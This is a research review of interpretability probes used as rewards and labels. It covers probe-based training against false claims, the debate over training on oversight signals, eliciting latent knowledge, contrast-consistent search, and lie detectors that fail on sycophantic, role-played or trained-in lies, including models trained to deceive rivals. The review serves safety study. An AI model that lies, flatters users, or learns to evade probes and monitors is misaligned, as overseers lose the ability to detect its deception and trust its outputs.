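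| Set-up | Reduction in false claims |
|---|---|
| Trained Gemma, no monitoring | 10% |
| Original Gemma with monitoring | 31% |
| Gemma fine-tuned on the graded data, with monitoring | 39% |
| Trained Gemma with monitoring | 57% |
| Trained Gemma with monitoring, best of 32 continuations | 58% |

More than half of the 58% was therefore available from the original model, once the probes flagged passages to check and the model's corrections were inserted into the text. Goodfire's post on *Features as Rewards* likewise attributes much of the effect of inserted corrections to the decision to insert them rather than to their quality. Reinforcement learning added about 26 points to the monitored system but only 10 when the model worked alone, so releasing the trained weights without the probes would provide only the smaller gain.

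Fine-tuning Gemma directly on the data for the reward probes improved the monitored system by only 8 points and did not change the number of false claims when the model worked alone. That result comes from a single run, but the gap between it and the reinforcement learning result is large. The grades seem to have been more useful as a reward than as data for imitation.

A comparison with an ordinary reward model, fine-tuned on the same 630,000 grades and given the same text, would be more informative. Without it, the experiment shows that a learned grader can replace one that needs much more compute, but not that the grader has to be a probe on Gemma's frozen states.

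Training had few visible side effects. The model averaged 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before, so it was not simply making fewer claims. Gemini rated its answers better than the original model's in 508 of 999 pairs. Accuracy on the exam benchmark MMLU fell by 2 points, and nine other benchmarks changed by at most 1 point. However, a fault in the monitored system disrupted about 3% of answers. In one of these, the model wrongly retracted its claim that a real US Supreme Court case existed, then alternated between describing the case and saying that it had never heard of it.

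Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final evaluation, so a systematic error in its judgement would improve the score without improving the answers. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand to guard against this.

### The price of a verdict

The main argument for probes here is their low cost. The first 300 training steps needed 9.8 million rewards. Getting them from Gemini, at $35 per thousand web searches, would have cost at least $344,064. Computing them with probes took 12.4 hours on 128 processors and cost $3,818, about a ninetieth as much.

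This comparison covers only the cost of running the two graders. Building the probes also required verdicts from Gemini. At the same price, and with one search each, grading the 660,000 corrections and retractions in the dataset would have cost about $23,000. Checking 5 million claims twice would have added far more, unless many claims shared a search. The saving is therefore smaller for a single training run, but it grows if developers reuse the probes for longer runs or other models.

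Asking Gemma to grade itself would need no labels. To compare this with using the probes, Prasad and colleagues had the original Gemma write 256 continuations for each flagged claim, then selected one using either the probes or Gemma's own rating of each continuation from 1 to 10. A random continuation fixed or correctly retracted a false claim 17% of the time. Selecting by Gemma's ratings raised this to 22%, and selecting by the probes raised it to 34%.

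The researchers conclude that Gemma's activations rank the continuations well but that Gemma cannot express the ranking in text when asked. However, the probes were trained on hundreds of thousands of graded examples, while the ratings used none. The experiment does not show how much of the 12-point gap would remain if a small classifier were trained on some of the same grades, with the probabilities of the ten ratings as its input.

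An earlier version of the project gives good reason not to train on a model's raw ratings of itself. It used Gemma's ratings as the reward, and the trained model made more false claims than the original.

### When a model trains on the probe's scores

A probe can be accurate on the outputs of one model and much less accurate after that model has trained on its scores. Reinforcement learning favours any text that scores well, including text that scores well by mistake. This is a separate problem from the failures that probes can have on new kinds of data without any such training. How serious it is depends on what the training can change:

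| Use of the probe | What training can change |
|---|---|
| Labels for a separate student | Only the student, since the labels already exist |
| Reward from a frozen model | The text that the probe scores |
| Reward from the model in training | The text and the hidden states |
| Gradients through the probe | The hidden states, with the probe's score as a direct target |

Probe-KD, Brown and Russell's method, belongs in the first row. Its student can copy the probe's errors but can't search for new ones, because the probe never scores the student's own answers. *Features as Rewards* belongs in the second row.

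The last two rows differ in how the probe enters the calculation. In standard reinforcement learning on text, the update for a response y is proportional to

A(y) · ∇ log π(y)

where A(y) is the reward compared with the average for similar responses. The probe's score is only a number that multiplies the gradient, so the update contains no derivative of the probe itself. Passing gradients through the probe means differentiating its score with respect to the model's weights. Training then has exact information about how to move the hidden states to change the score.

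In *Features as Rewards*, the reward probes seem to have kept working after the model was trained with them. The researchers ran the probes on both the trained model's hidden states and the frozen model's, and used each version to choose the best of 32 continuations. The chosen continuations succeeded about 55% of the time in both cases. The monitoring probes, which never supplied rewards, detected 61% of false claims in the trained model's answers, compared with 62% before training.

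This is strong evidence that the change in weights did not disturb the probes' rankings, but weaker evidence that the rankings are still useful. Choosing the best of 32 by probe score raised the success rate from 17% to 31% in the original Gemma, but only from 52% to 55% in the trained model. The model may have already learned most of what it could from the probes' scores. The remaining failures may also be ones that the probes cannot detect, in which case further training on their scores would not help.

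In a student project at Stanford, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a small Qwen model on arithmetic puzzles and found that a linear probe could identify its correct solutions almost perfectly. When they added the probe's score to the reward, the model's performance collapsed. A probe can therefore be accurate on existing solutions and still make a poor reward. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) found that training on probe scores also made models harder to read in some settings, although sufficiently strong regularisation and penalties reliably kept the models honest.

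### Should interpretability stay out of training?

A public dispute over that risk began in early 2026. In February, Goodfire's chief scientist, Thomas McGrath, published *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay proposing to use interpretability to guide training. He argues that developers now train a model, evaluate it, change something and try again. If they had tools that show what a model is learning from each example, they could steer training while it is under way. He cites the work on false claims as an early example.

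Many AI safety researchers hope to use the same tools to examine a finished model for signs of deception that its behaviour doesn't reveal, and for that they need a tool that training has never optimised against. If a developer trains a model until a lie detector no longer flags it, the model may have become honest or the detector may have stopped working. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a forum post that asks whether Goodfire is managing this risk, calls the approach an instance of "The Most Forbidden Technique", safety researchers' name for training on the signals they need for oversight. The post objects that optimisation pressure on any interpretability technique eventually degrades it.

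Some critics worry more about incentives than about any particular experiment. A method that appears to remove bad behaviour is attractive to a developer under pressure to release a model, even if no one has shown that an independent check still works. These critics think the burden of proof should be on the developer, but expect that in practice it will fall on whoever objects.

McGrath accepts that the worry is reasonable, and that simple methods which pass gradients through a probe do have this problem. He proposes training with one set of techniques and testing with another. Training needs tools that use little compute, such as probes, because they have to run millions of times. Developers test a finished model only occasionally, so they can use slower and more thorough methods. McGrath concedes that this separation is hypothetical so far. Even with separate tools, those that rely on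 the same assumptions about how models represent information could all fail together.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, has defended research in this area without claiming that developers should apply it to their most advanced models. He argues that all training optimises some imperfect measure of what people want, and that experiments should settle whether internal measures are more fragile than behavioural ones. He suggests that hidden states might also help with goals that are hard to define from behaviour, such as training a model to act well for the right reasons and not only because it can tell that someone is watching. He also doubts that interpretability is yet reliable enough to serve as the final test that critics want to protect. He worries more about methods that keep retraining the probe than about those that leave it fixed, because researchers can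 probably still fit a new probe after training with a fixed one.

A blanket ban on using probes as rewards is hard to defend, because an ordinary reward model is a linear layer on hidden states and developers have trained on such scores for years. But like Goodfire's frozen Gemma, the reward model is usually a separate network from the model it trains. Its long use is therefore little evidence about rewards read from the model in training, where optimization puts pressure on the hidden states that auditors want to examine.

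Goodfire's results only partly answer the critics. The probes read a frozen model and still worked after 360 training steps, but the honest behaviour in this task, stating what the model knows and withdrawing the rest, was easy to learn. The critics worry mainly about deception, where honesty may score worse on the task itself. An experiment could address this by training a model with some probes as the reward, keeping others out of training, and then testing both sets on known cases of deception.

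## Can a probe be trained when nobody can check the labels?

Gold labels are hardest to get where a probe would be most useful, such as on a long technical argument that no available expert can verify. Researchers have tried two main ways around this. One is to train a probe on easy questions and apply it to hard ones. The other is to search the hidden states, without using labels, for a pattern that truth should have. Both rely on an assumption in place of the missing labels, and most of the evidence is about when those assumptions fail.

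### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem through an imaginary security system that guards a diamond. A network called the predictor takes a camera's view and a planned series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out the plan whose video looks best. Some plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. If a plan ends with a fake diamond on the pedestal or a hacked camera, the video will still look fine.

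To predict that video correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its computation. The proposal therefore adds a second output, the reporter, that reads this computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. A probe on a language model has much the same role. People can label only the simple scenes they fully understand, so the reporter has to generalise from those to the rest.

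Two different reporters would fit these labels. A "direct translator" converts what the predictor has computed about the diamond into an answer, while a "human simulator" computes what a person would conclude from watching the video. They give the same answers on every scene that people understand, so they have the same training loss. If someone steals the diamond and hacks the camera to hide the theft, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, but the simulator reports that it is safe.

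Mistakes in the labels favour the simulator. If people misjudge 10 of 1,000 training scenes, the translator's answers conflict with 10 labels and the simulator's with none. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject any training strategy that could produce a human simulator. How often training would produce one is an empirical question.

### Contrast-consistent search

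Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without human labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that "Yes" and "No" cannot both be the right answer to a clear question. It turns each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", into a pair of texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No", and saves the model's last-token hidden state for each text.

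The two states differ because one text is true and the other false, but also because the texts end in different words. To remove the effect of the words, CCS subtracts the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state and the average "No" state from every "No" state. Without this step, a probe could reach a perfect score just by detecting the word "Yes". A linear probe then assigns each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version. Training minimises the average of

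[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term, consistency, is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second, confidence, is zero when at least one of them is zero. The table shows why the loss needs both.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency | Confidence | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
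| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A probe trained only for consistency could answer 0.5 every time, and one trained only for confidence could answer 0 every time. CCS answers a question by averaging p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. In the third row this gives (0.8 + 0.7)/2 = 0.75, so the answer is "Yes".

The first two rows have the same loss although they give opposite answers. CCS can therefore find a direction that separates true from false without indicating which end is true. Burns and colleagues scored the probe both ways on the test set and kept the better result, so they used gold labels to make one binary choice. They also describe a way to make this choice, in principle, without labels.

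Across ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Comparing the probabilities of the two answers gave 62.8%, or 67.2% with a threshold that balanced the answers. A probe trained on gold labels reached 83.7%. More than half of CCS's four-point gain over the balanced threshold came from one model, T5, where it led by 12.7 points, while with RoBERTa it trailed by 2.2. These models are several generations old, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest.

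A more relevant test put questions with wrong answers at the start of the prompt to mislead the model. This didn't affect most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS on the same model was still 83.8% accurate.

### Other features that satisfy the loss

CCS assumes that few features besides truth are consistent under negation. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that a probe can minimize the loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, not just truth. Let h be 1 if the question has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise. Consider a probe that outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The consistency term is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The confidence term is also zero, because either h or 1 − h is zero. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, even though its answers depend only on the number of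 letters.

A second theorem applies to any probe and any set of questions. Replacing p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ on those questions reverses the probe's answers to them but leaves a symmetrical version of the loss unchanged.

The theorems do not show that a linear probe on real hidden states could compute such functions, or that training would find them. The probe must give opposite outputs for the two texts in a pair, so it can use the number of letters only if the hidden states encode how that number combines with the final "Yes" or "No". Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested whether this kind of failure happens in practice.

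"Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" tested contrast-consistent search (CCS) and two other label-free methods on film reviews, using Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Each prompt ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The methods classified the reviews' sentiment no better than chance. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, detected the added word with 100% accuracy. In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice as an expert and included her randomly chosen opinion of the review. The label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment.

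In another test, the prompt showed Alice sorting texts by topic and always giving the wrong answer for companies, because she dislikes capitalism. It didn't include her opinion on the text being classified. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given. Probes trained on gold labels worked well in all these experiments, so the hidden states still contained the right answers.

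The consistency term may not matter much. One of the other methods uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction in which the differences between paired states vary most. It doesn't use consistency, yet its predictions were similar to those of CCS.

### Consistency and belief

Levinstein and Herrmann reached a similar conclusion in *Still no lie detector for language models* (2023). According to Farquhar and colleagues, they found that CCS sometimes learns features uncorrelated with truth, and argued that consistency alone cannot guarantee that a probe has identified truth. Consistency also doesn't justify calling a CCS probe's output the model's belief, because a language model can represent other things that should be consistent, such as the plot of a novel. Training labels need to be true whether or not they reflect the model's beliefs.

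Burns replies that a model may contain other features that behave like truth, but if there are only a few, researchers can list the candidates and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues answer that there are probably many, because predicting text from the internet requires a model to represent what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each of these sets of beliefs can be consistent.

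The number of candidates may matter less than whether anyone can tell them apart. In principle, ten labels can single out one of about a thousand candidates, if each label rules out half of those that remain. But truth and "what an expert would conclude" agree on every question that experts can answer correctly, so no number of correct expert labels would separate them, which is the human simulator problem again.

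### Models that answer falsely for Bob

To measure how serious the problem is, researchers need models that give false answers to questions whose true answers are known. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues made 96 such models for *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023) by fine-tuning eight open models on each of 12 tasks. These models answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice but make systematic errors when it mentions Bob. In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. For 24 + 31, the model should accept 55 for Alice and 65 for Bob.

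In the most demanding test, they trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions asked for Alice and applied them to the hardest quarter of those asked for Bob. This training leaves an ambiguity like the one in the vault, because "the correct answer" and "what the model will output" fit Alice's labels equally well.

They measured how much of the gap between Bob's performance and Alice's a probe recovers:

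(AUC of the probe − AUC for Bob) / (AUC for Alice − AUC for Bob)

On hard questions, the reference AUC was 0.53 for Bob and 0.87 for Alice. The best probe reached 0.79, about three quarters of the way from Bob's AUC to Alice's. The table shows the averages over models and tasks.

| Probe | Training questions | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, with labels, on contrast pairs | Alice, easy | 75% |
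| Linear, with labels, on the prompt alone | Alice, easy | 68% |
| CCS | Alice, easy | 54% |
| CCS | All | 15% |
| PCA | Alice, easy | 54% |
| PCA | All | 36% |

CCS is attractive mainly because it can train on questions that nobody can label, but training on them made it much worse here. It was also sensitive to phrasing. When the researchers mixed different prompt wordings for Mistral 7B, the share CCS recovered fell from 67% to about zero, while the best labelled probe's share fell only from 87% to 83%.

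Probes on the middle layers mostly tracked the truth, but those on later layers sometimes followed Bob. To choose a layer without labels for hard questions, Mallen and colleagues took the earliest one where the probe's margin over chance on the training distribution was at least 95% of its maximum. The one advantage of the label-free probes was that they seldom switched to following Bob. CCS's performance on Alice's easy questions was a good guide to its performance on Bob's hard ones, whereas a labelled probe could do very well on the easy questions and still fail on the hard ones.

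"Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models" also tests a way to detect untrustworthy answers without determining the right answers. The method records the outputs of the probes at all layers on Alice's easy questions, then measures how far the outputs for each new question lie from the usual pattern. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUC of about 0.94. The method assumes that false answers come from an unusual internal process, which is plausible when fine-tuning has just added such a process.

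### Planted and natural falsehoods

The quirky models may make the task too easy, because they learned to answer both truthfully and falsely depending on the name in the prompt. In the main experiments, the fine-tuning also changed the weights in only a limited way. When Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights instead, the share recovered by the best probe fell from 76% to 69% on the models they compared. They also point out that their experiments do not cover a harder case, in which a model never tracks the truth but always uses a process that happens to give correct answers wherever people can check them. A probe would then have no truth-tracking process to learn from.

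*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) uses false statements that models already make, rather than planted errors. Chinese developers train their models to censor politically sensitive topics, and Qwen3 models often make false statements about the Tiananmen protests or the treatment of Uyghurs. The models sometimes answer correctly, which indicates that they have the information. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to generate 960 candidate questions on such topics. They selected 100 that Qwen3-32B tended to answer inaccurately, used 90 of them as the test set, and compiled more than 1,500 facts to check the answers against.

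Linear probes trained on unrelated true and false statements could detect the censored model's false responses. Asking the model to judge its own responses was about as accurate and came close to an upper bound set by an uncensored model, so the censored model could recognise many of its own false answers. The probes' advantage was that they needed less compute.

Planted falsehoods can also be harder to detect than other kinds. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, compared lies induced by prompts with lies from 13 reasoning models trained to hold hidden beliefs. On prompted lies, detectors based on activations or output probabilities worked better with more capable models, across 31 models of up to a trillion parameters. All of these detectors did much worse on the trained models. A judge that read the models' written reasoning still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney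 had used that reasoning to verify the beliefs. A probe's success on one kind of falsehood is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another.

### From easy questions to hard ones

A probe trained on easy questions will work on hard ones only if the same pattern in the hidden states separates true from false in both. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that it often does not. Probes trained on simple factual statements transferred well to other simple statements but poorly to three harder factual tasks, whichever prompt the researchers used.

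A lack of suitable training questions isn't the only reason probes do poorly. On a harder task that involves counting within a list of five cities, even a probe trained on that task had an AUC of only about 0.8. Shortening the list to three cities hardly helped. The model may not have worked out the answer in a form that a linear probe can use, in which case training on easier questions won't help.

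*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) reports a similar problem with whole models, which did not consistently improve on harder questions when trained on easier ones. This contradicts earlier claims that easy training data might be enough.

### Labels that predict each other

The most successful label-free method so far does not use a probe. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for a set of labels that fit together according to the model's output probabilities. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), tries to maximise

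α · Σ log P(label | its question, all other labelled examples) − (number of contradictions)

where α sets the balance between the two parts. The sum measures how well the model can predict each label after seeing the others in its prompt. If it gives each of ten labels a probability of 0.9, the sum is −1.05, and if it gives each 0.6, the sum is −5.11. Labelling every claim "true" would also make the labels easy to predict. The second part prevents this by penalising contradictions, such as marking two different answers to one sum as correct.

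Trying every combination of labels is impossible, so ICM starts with about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time. It picks the label to which the model gives the highest probability given the others, repairs any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score rises. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, but less often as the search goes on.

Llama 3 models fine-tuned on these labels did about as well as models fine-tuned on gold labels at spotting common misconceptions and at checking solutions to arithmetic problems. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with human labels, but it scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code.

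The most relevant test of ICM was to guess which of two blog posts a man had written. ICM reached 80% accuracy, the same as with gold labels, while human annotators reached 60%. A method that had learned to imitate those annotators would presumably have scored closer to 60%, so this is some evidence that ICM did not produce a human simulator, at least on a task where people have no strong shared misconception.

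ICM depends on the desired concept already being salient to the model. Wen and colleagues showed this with a set of poems in which the poem that mentioned the sun always counted as "better". ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model's representation of a good poem implied that rule.

### Breaking the assumptions

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these approaches on data designed to be less convenient than ordinary benchmarks. It replaced ICM with a related method that needs less compute and repeatedly labels examples by prompting the model with its own earlier labels.

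| Method | Assumption that replaces gold labels |
|---|---|
| CCS and PCA | Truth is the most prominent feature that changes between the two versions of a statement |
| Repeated self-labelling | The labels that the model settles on reflect the concept in the prompt |
| Probe trained on easy questions | The same direction separates true from false on hard questions |

Prominent features other than truth misled most methods. When the prompt for an arithmetic problem mentioned that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation to that solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2. The researchers also asked for the factual correctness of statements by politicians and others from a fact-checking website, but almost every method produced labels that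 matched the statements' political leaning better than their correctness. The exceptions combined many PCA directions.

CCS and PCA also did much worse when every solution in the training set was correct. In that case every "Yes" version is true, so subtracting the average "Yes" state should remove some of the information about truth. The same reasoning applies when every solution is wrong, but there the two methods did as well as usual or better.

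A more practical task was detecting malicious computer commands when 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe. The only method to exceed an AUC of 0.75 was a probe trained on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger. It reached 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 with the 8B model.

The researchers also mixed arithmetic solutions with political opinions, which have no agreed truth value. A good method should give the opinions scores near the middle. Some methods ranked the arithmetic solutions with an AUC above 0.8, but all of them were nearly as confident about the opinions. Soft labels from such a method would teach a student to be confident about questions that have no correct answer.

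Combining CCS with easy labelled questions, or averaging many probes, sometimes helped, but not reliably. The researchers also briefly tried the method from *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), which groups similar pairs of hidden states and normalises each group separately to reduce the influence of distracting features. This did not change their conclusions. They did not test methods that fine-tune the model, as ICM does in its main experiments.

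Canavan and colleagues could see these failures only because they had gold labels. They also used such labels to choose the layer and to decide which end of a probe's direction meant "true". Someone labelling questions nobody can check would have to make both choices some other way, and could not directly tell if the probe was sorting statements by political leaning.

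## Do probe labels stay accurate on new kinds of data?

Probes usually become less accurate on data that differ from their training data, and sometimes they do worse than an untrained method based on the model's output. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes to predict how correct a model's answers are, varying how much the training data differed from the test data. The table shows results for short answers, on a scale where 1 is the best possible ranking of answers by correctness and 0 is a random one. The probe reads a middle layer and has the same design as Azaria and Mitchell's.

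| Probe's training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| The same dataset | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Several other datasets, some on the same task | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| One other dataset on the same task | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Several datasets on a different task | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| One dataset on a different task | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| None (probability of the answer) | 0.57 | 0.64 |

On familiar data, the probe scored 0.06 higher than the answer's probability with Llama and 0.06 lower with Gemma. On new data, it always scored lower, by at least 0.11. With longer answers, the probe's score fell from 0.32 on familiar data to 0.12 or less on new data.

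Milder changes can be harmless. In *Legible Failures* (2026), probes that detect when a model mixes up facts in its prompt still outperformed the model's own confidence in all six models tested when the vocabulary or filler text was new.

A detector can also score well on a test set overall but poorly on part of it. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports lie detectors with AUCs of 0.94 and 0.98 on held-out responses. Most of the lies in those responses followed an instruction to lie. On the 4% to 9% of lies that did not, the AUCs were between 0.53 and 0.72.

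### When truth and style coincide

A probe can be perfectly accurate on held-out data and useless on other kinds of data, as a small example shows. Suppose each hidden state contains two numbers, t and 2s, where t is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and s is 1 for formal wording and −1 for informal wording. In the training data, every true statement comes from a formally worded encyclopedia and every false one from an informally worded forum, so t and s are always equal.

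Any probe with positive weights on both numbers separates these classes perfectly, so the labels don't determine the weights. Most training methods penalise large weights, which leads them to give the larger weight to the number that varies more. Here the weights are in the ratio 1 to 2, and the probe's score is proportional to t + 4s.

| Test data | True statements score | False statements score | AUC |
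|---|---|---|---|
| Same pattern as in training | 5 | −5 | 1 |
| Wording unrelated to truth | 5 or −3 | 3 or −5 | 0.75 |
| True statements informal, false ones formal | −3 | 3 | 0 |

Held-out statements from the same two websites test the probe only on the case in the first row. If the training data also included an equal number of labelled statements like those in the last row, the weight on wording would fall to zero and the probe would be right in all three cases.

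### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, studied how far probes for truth transfer in Llama 3.3 70B. They used true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethics. Two further datasets contained less usual lies:

- **Sycophantic lies.** The model answers a science question, then sees it again with a note from a user who claims expertise and prefers another answer. Switching to the user's answer counts as a lie.
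- **Expectation-inverted lies.** The prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest. A true statement then violates the user's expectation, so it counts as the lie.

Every probe had an AUC above 0.95 on its own kind of data. Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth also worked well on the other four, but their AUC was only about 0.55 on the two sets of lies. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lies had an AUC of about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth.

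A result below 0.5 is expected there, because the expectation-inverted labels are the reverse of factual accuracy. Someone who wants factual labels would call a true statement true whatever the prompt, so whether this result counts as a failure depends partly on how the labels are defined. The failure on sycophantic lies is more worrying because it remained when the researchers kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly, so the probes were missing plainly wrong answers.

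A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each, about as well as the best probe trained on a single dataset. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists but that training on one kind of data does not find it. After removing the general directions from the hidden states, they could still train probes that worked on one kind of data and were close to chance on the rest. They hypothesize that directions of every degree of generality coexist and that a probe trained on one dataset picks up a mixture of them.

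Earlier results conflict on whether probes transfer between tasks. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) concluded that each task has its own truth direction, because probes trained on one task failed on others. But *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple factual statements did better on the exam benchmark MMLU than probes trained on MMLU itself. Both results are possible if what a probe picks up depends on its training data.

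A probe's accuracy on new kinds of data also depends on how the model was trained. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUC of 0.74 in the base version of Llama 70B, but only 0.62 in the chat version. A probe that works on one version of a model therefore needs to be tested again on other versions.

### When two directions are really alike

Probes trained on the same kind of data can have very different weight vectors. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) trained ten probes, each on a different set of 500 comments from one dataset. The average cosine similarity between their weight vectors was only 0.25, where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular.

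However, cosine similarity counts every dimension equally, including those in which the hidden states hardly vary. Ying and colleagues therefore weight it by the covariance matrix Σ of the new data. For probes with weights u and v, the Mahalanobis cosine similarity is

uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv)

which equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on those data. Suppose u is (1, 3), v is (1, −3), and the two dimensions are uncorrelated, with variances of 1 and 0.01. The ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, which makes the probes look almost opposite. The weighted version is (1 − 0.09)/(1 + 0.09) = 0.83, because the dimension on which they disagree barely affects their scores.

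A probe's similarity to another probe trained on the new data can predict how well it will transfer. Mahalanobis cosine similarity, a weighted form of cosine similarity, explained 98% of the variance in AUC across pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for the unweighted form. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, derive the relationship for balanced classes whose scores follow normal distributions. If the new classes are also well separated, a similarity of 0 gives an AUC of 0.5, and a similarity of 0.5 gives about 0.79. The method is more useful for explaining failures than for predicting them, because training the comparison probe requires labels for the new data, and anyone with those labels can measure the AUC directly.

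### An AUC of 0.006

A probe can fail almost completely on data where another probe is perfect. Jayabahu (2026) demonstrated this in *The Truth Was Never Gone* with a game in which the prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit to a user who claims to be an ally and the opposite bit to a user who claims to be a rival.

In conversations with allies, the true bit always equals the answer that the game prescribes, so a probe trained on them to predict the bit could learn either one. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement between two possible labels "perfect aliasing". It is a measurable form of the ambiguity between the direct translator and the human simulator.

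With rivals, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always opposite, so a probe's AUCs for the two add up to 1. Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B by reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals every time. At the last layer, the probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUC of 0.006 for the true bit, so it detected the prescribed answer almost perfectly. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals reached 1.000 for the true bit on the same hidden states, so the first probe's low AUC is not evidence that the model had learned to hide the truth.

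The second probe had about twice as many training examples and also had labels for the rival conversations, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of separating the two targets. The second probe may also be reading a copy of the bit from the prompt. However, copying cannot explain every case. In a variant where an instructed Gemma had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, a probe trained on both kinds of conversation stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 at a later layer.

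Aliasing can cause this failure but doesn't always. One Llama model gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, yet the probe trained on allies still had an AUC of 0.815. In the models where the probe failed at the last layer, the same kind of probe was often perfect at earlier layers. Mallen and colleagues found a similar pattern in models that answer falsely for Bob.

In Jayabahu's experiment, good results on familiar data did not show which probes would fail on new data. Jayabahu tested Llama 3.1 8B with 14 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals and, for each instruction, trained a new probe on conversations with allies. These probes' AUCs on rival conversations ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, trained with one reference instruction and kept unchanged, had AUCs between 0.875 and 1.000. For one instruction, the new probe and the unchanged one both classified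 every held-out ally conversation correctly, but their AUCs on rival conversations were 0.080 and 0.986, respectively.

### Flat-earthers and medieval physicians

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier linear probes on false statements that models make while playing a role. They asked three models questions such as whether the Earth travels around the Sun, once as an ordinary assistant and once as one of 15 characters who would get the answer wrong, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They kept only questions that the ordinary assistant answered correctly.

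Every false answer in the original responses follows a character prompt, so the label can be inferred from the prompt. In a harder version, the researchers placed both the true and the false answer after the same character prompt. They also built three tests in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In the compliance test, for example, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to rank "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, above "[11]".

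The table shows AUCs on Llama 3.3 70B for five of the earlier probes, one of them in two versions, and for a new probe the researchers designed.

| Probe's training data | Original prompts | Same character prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts as plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| Simple facts in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
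| Stories in which a character has a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Replies to the follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

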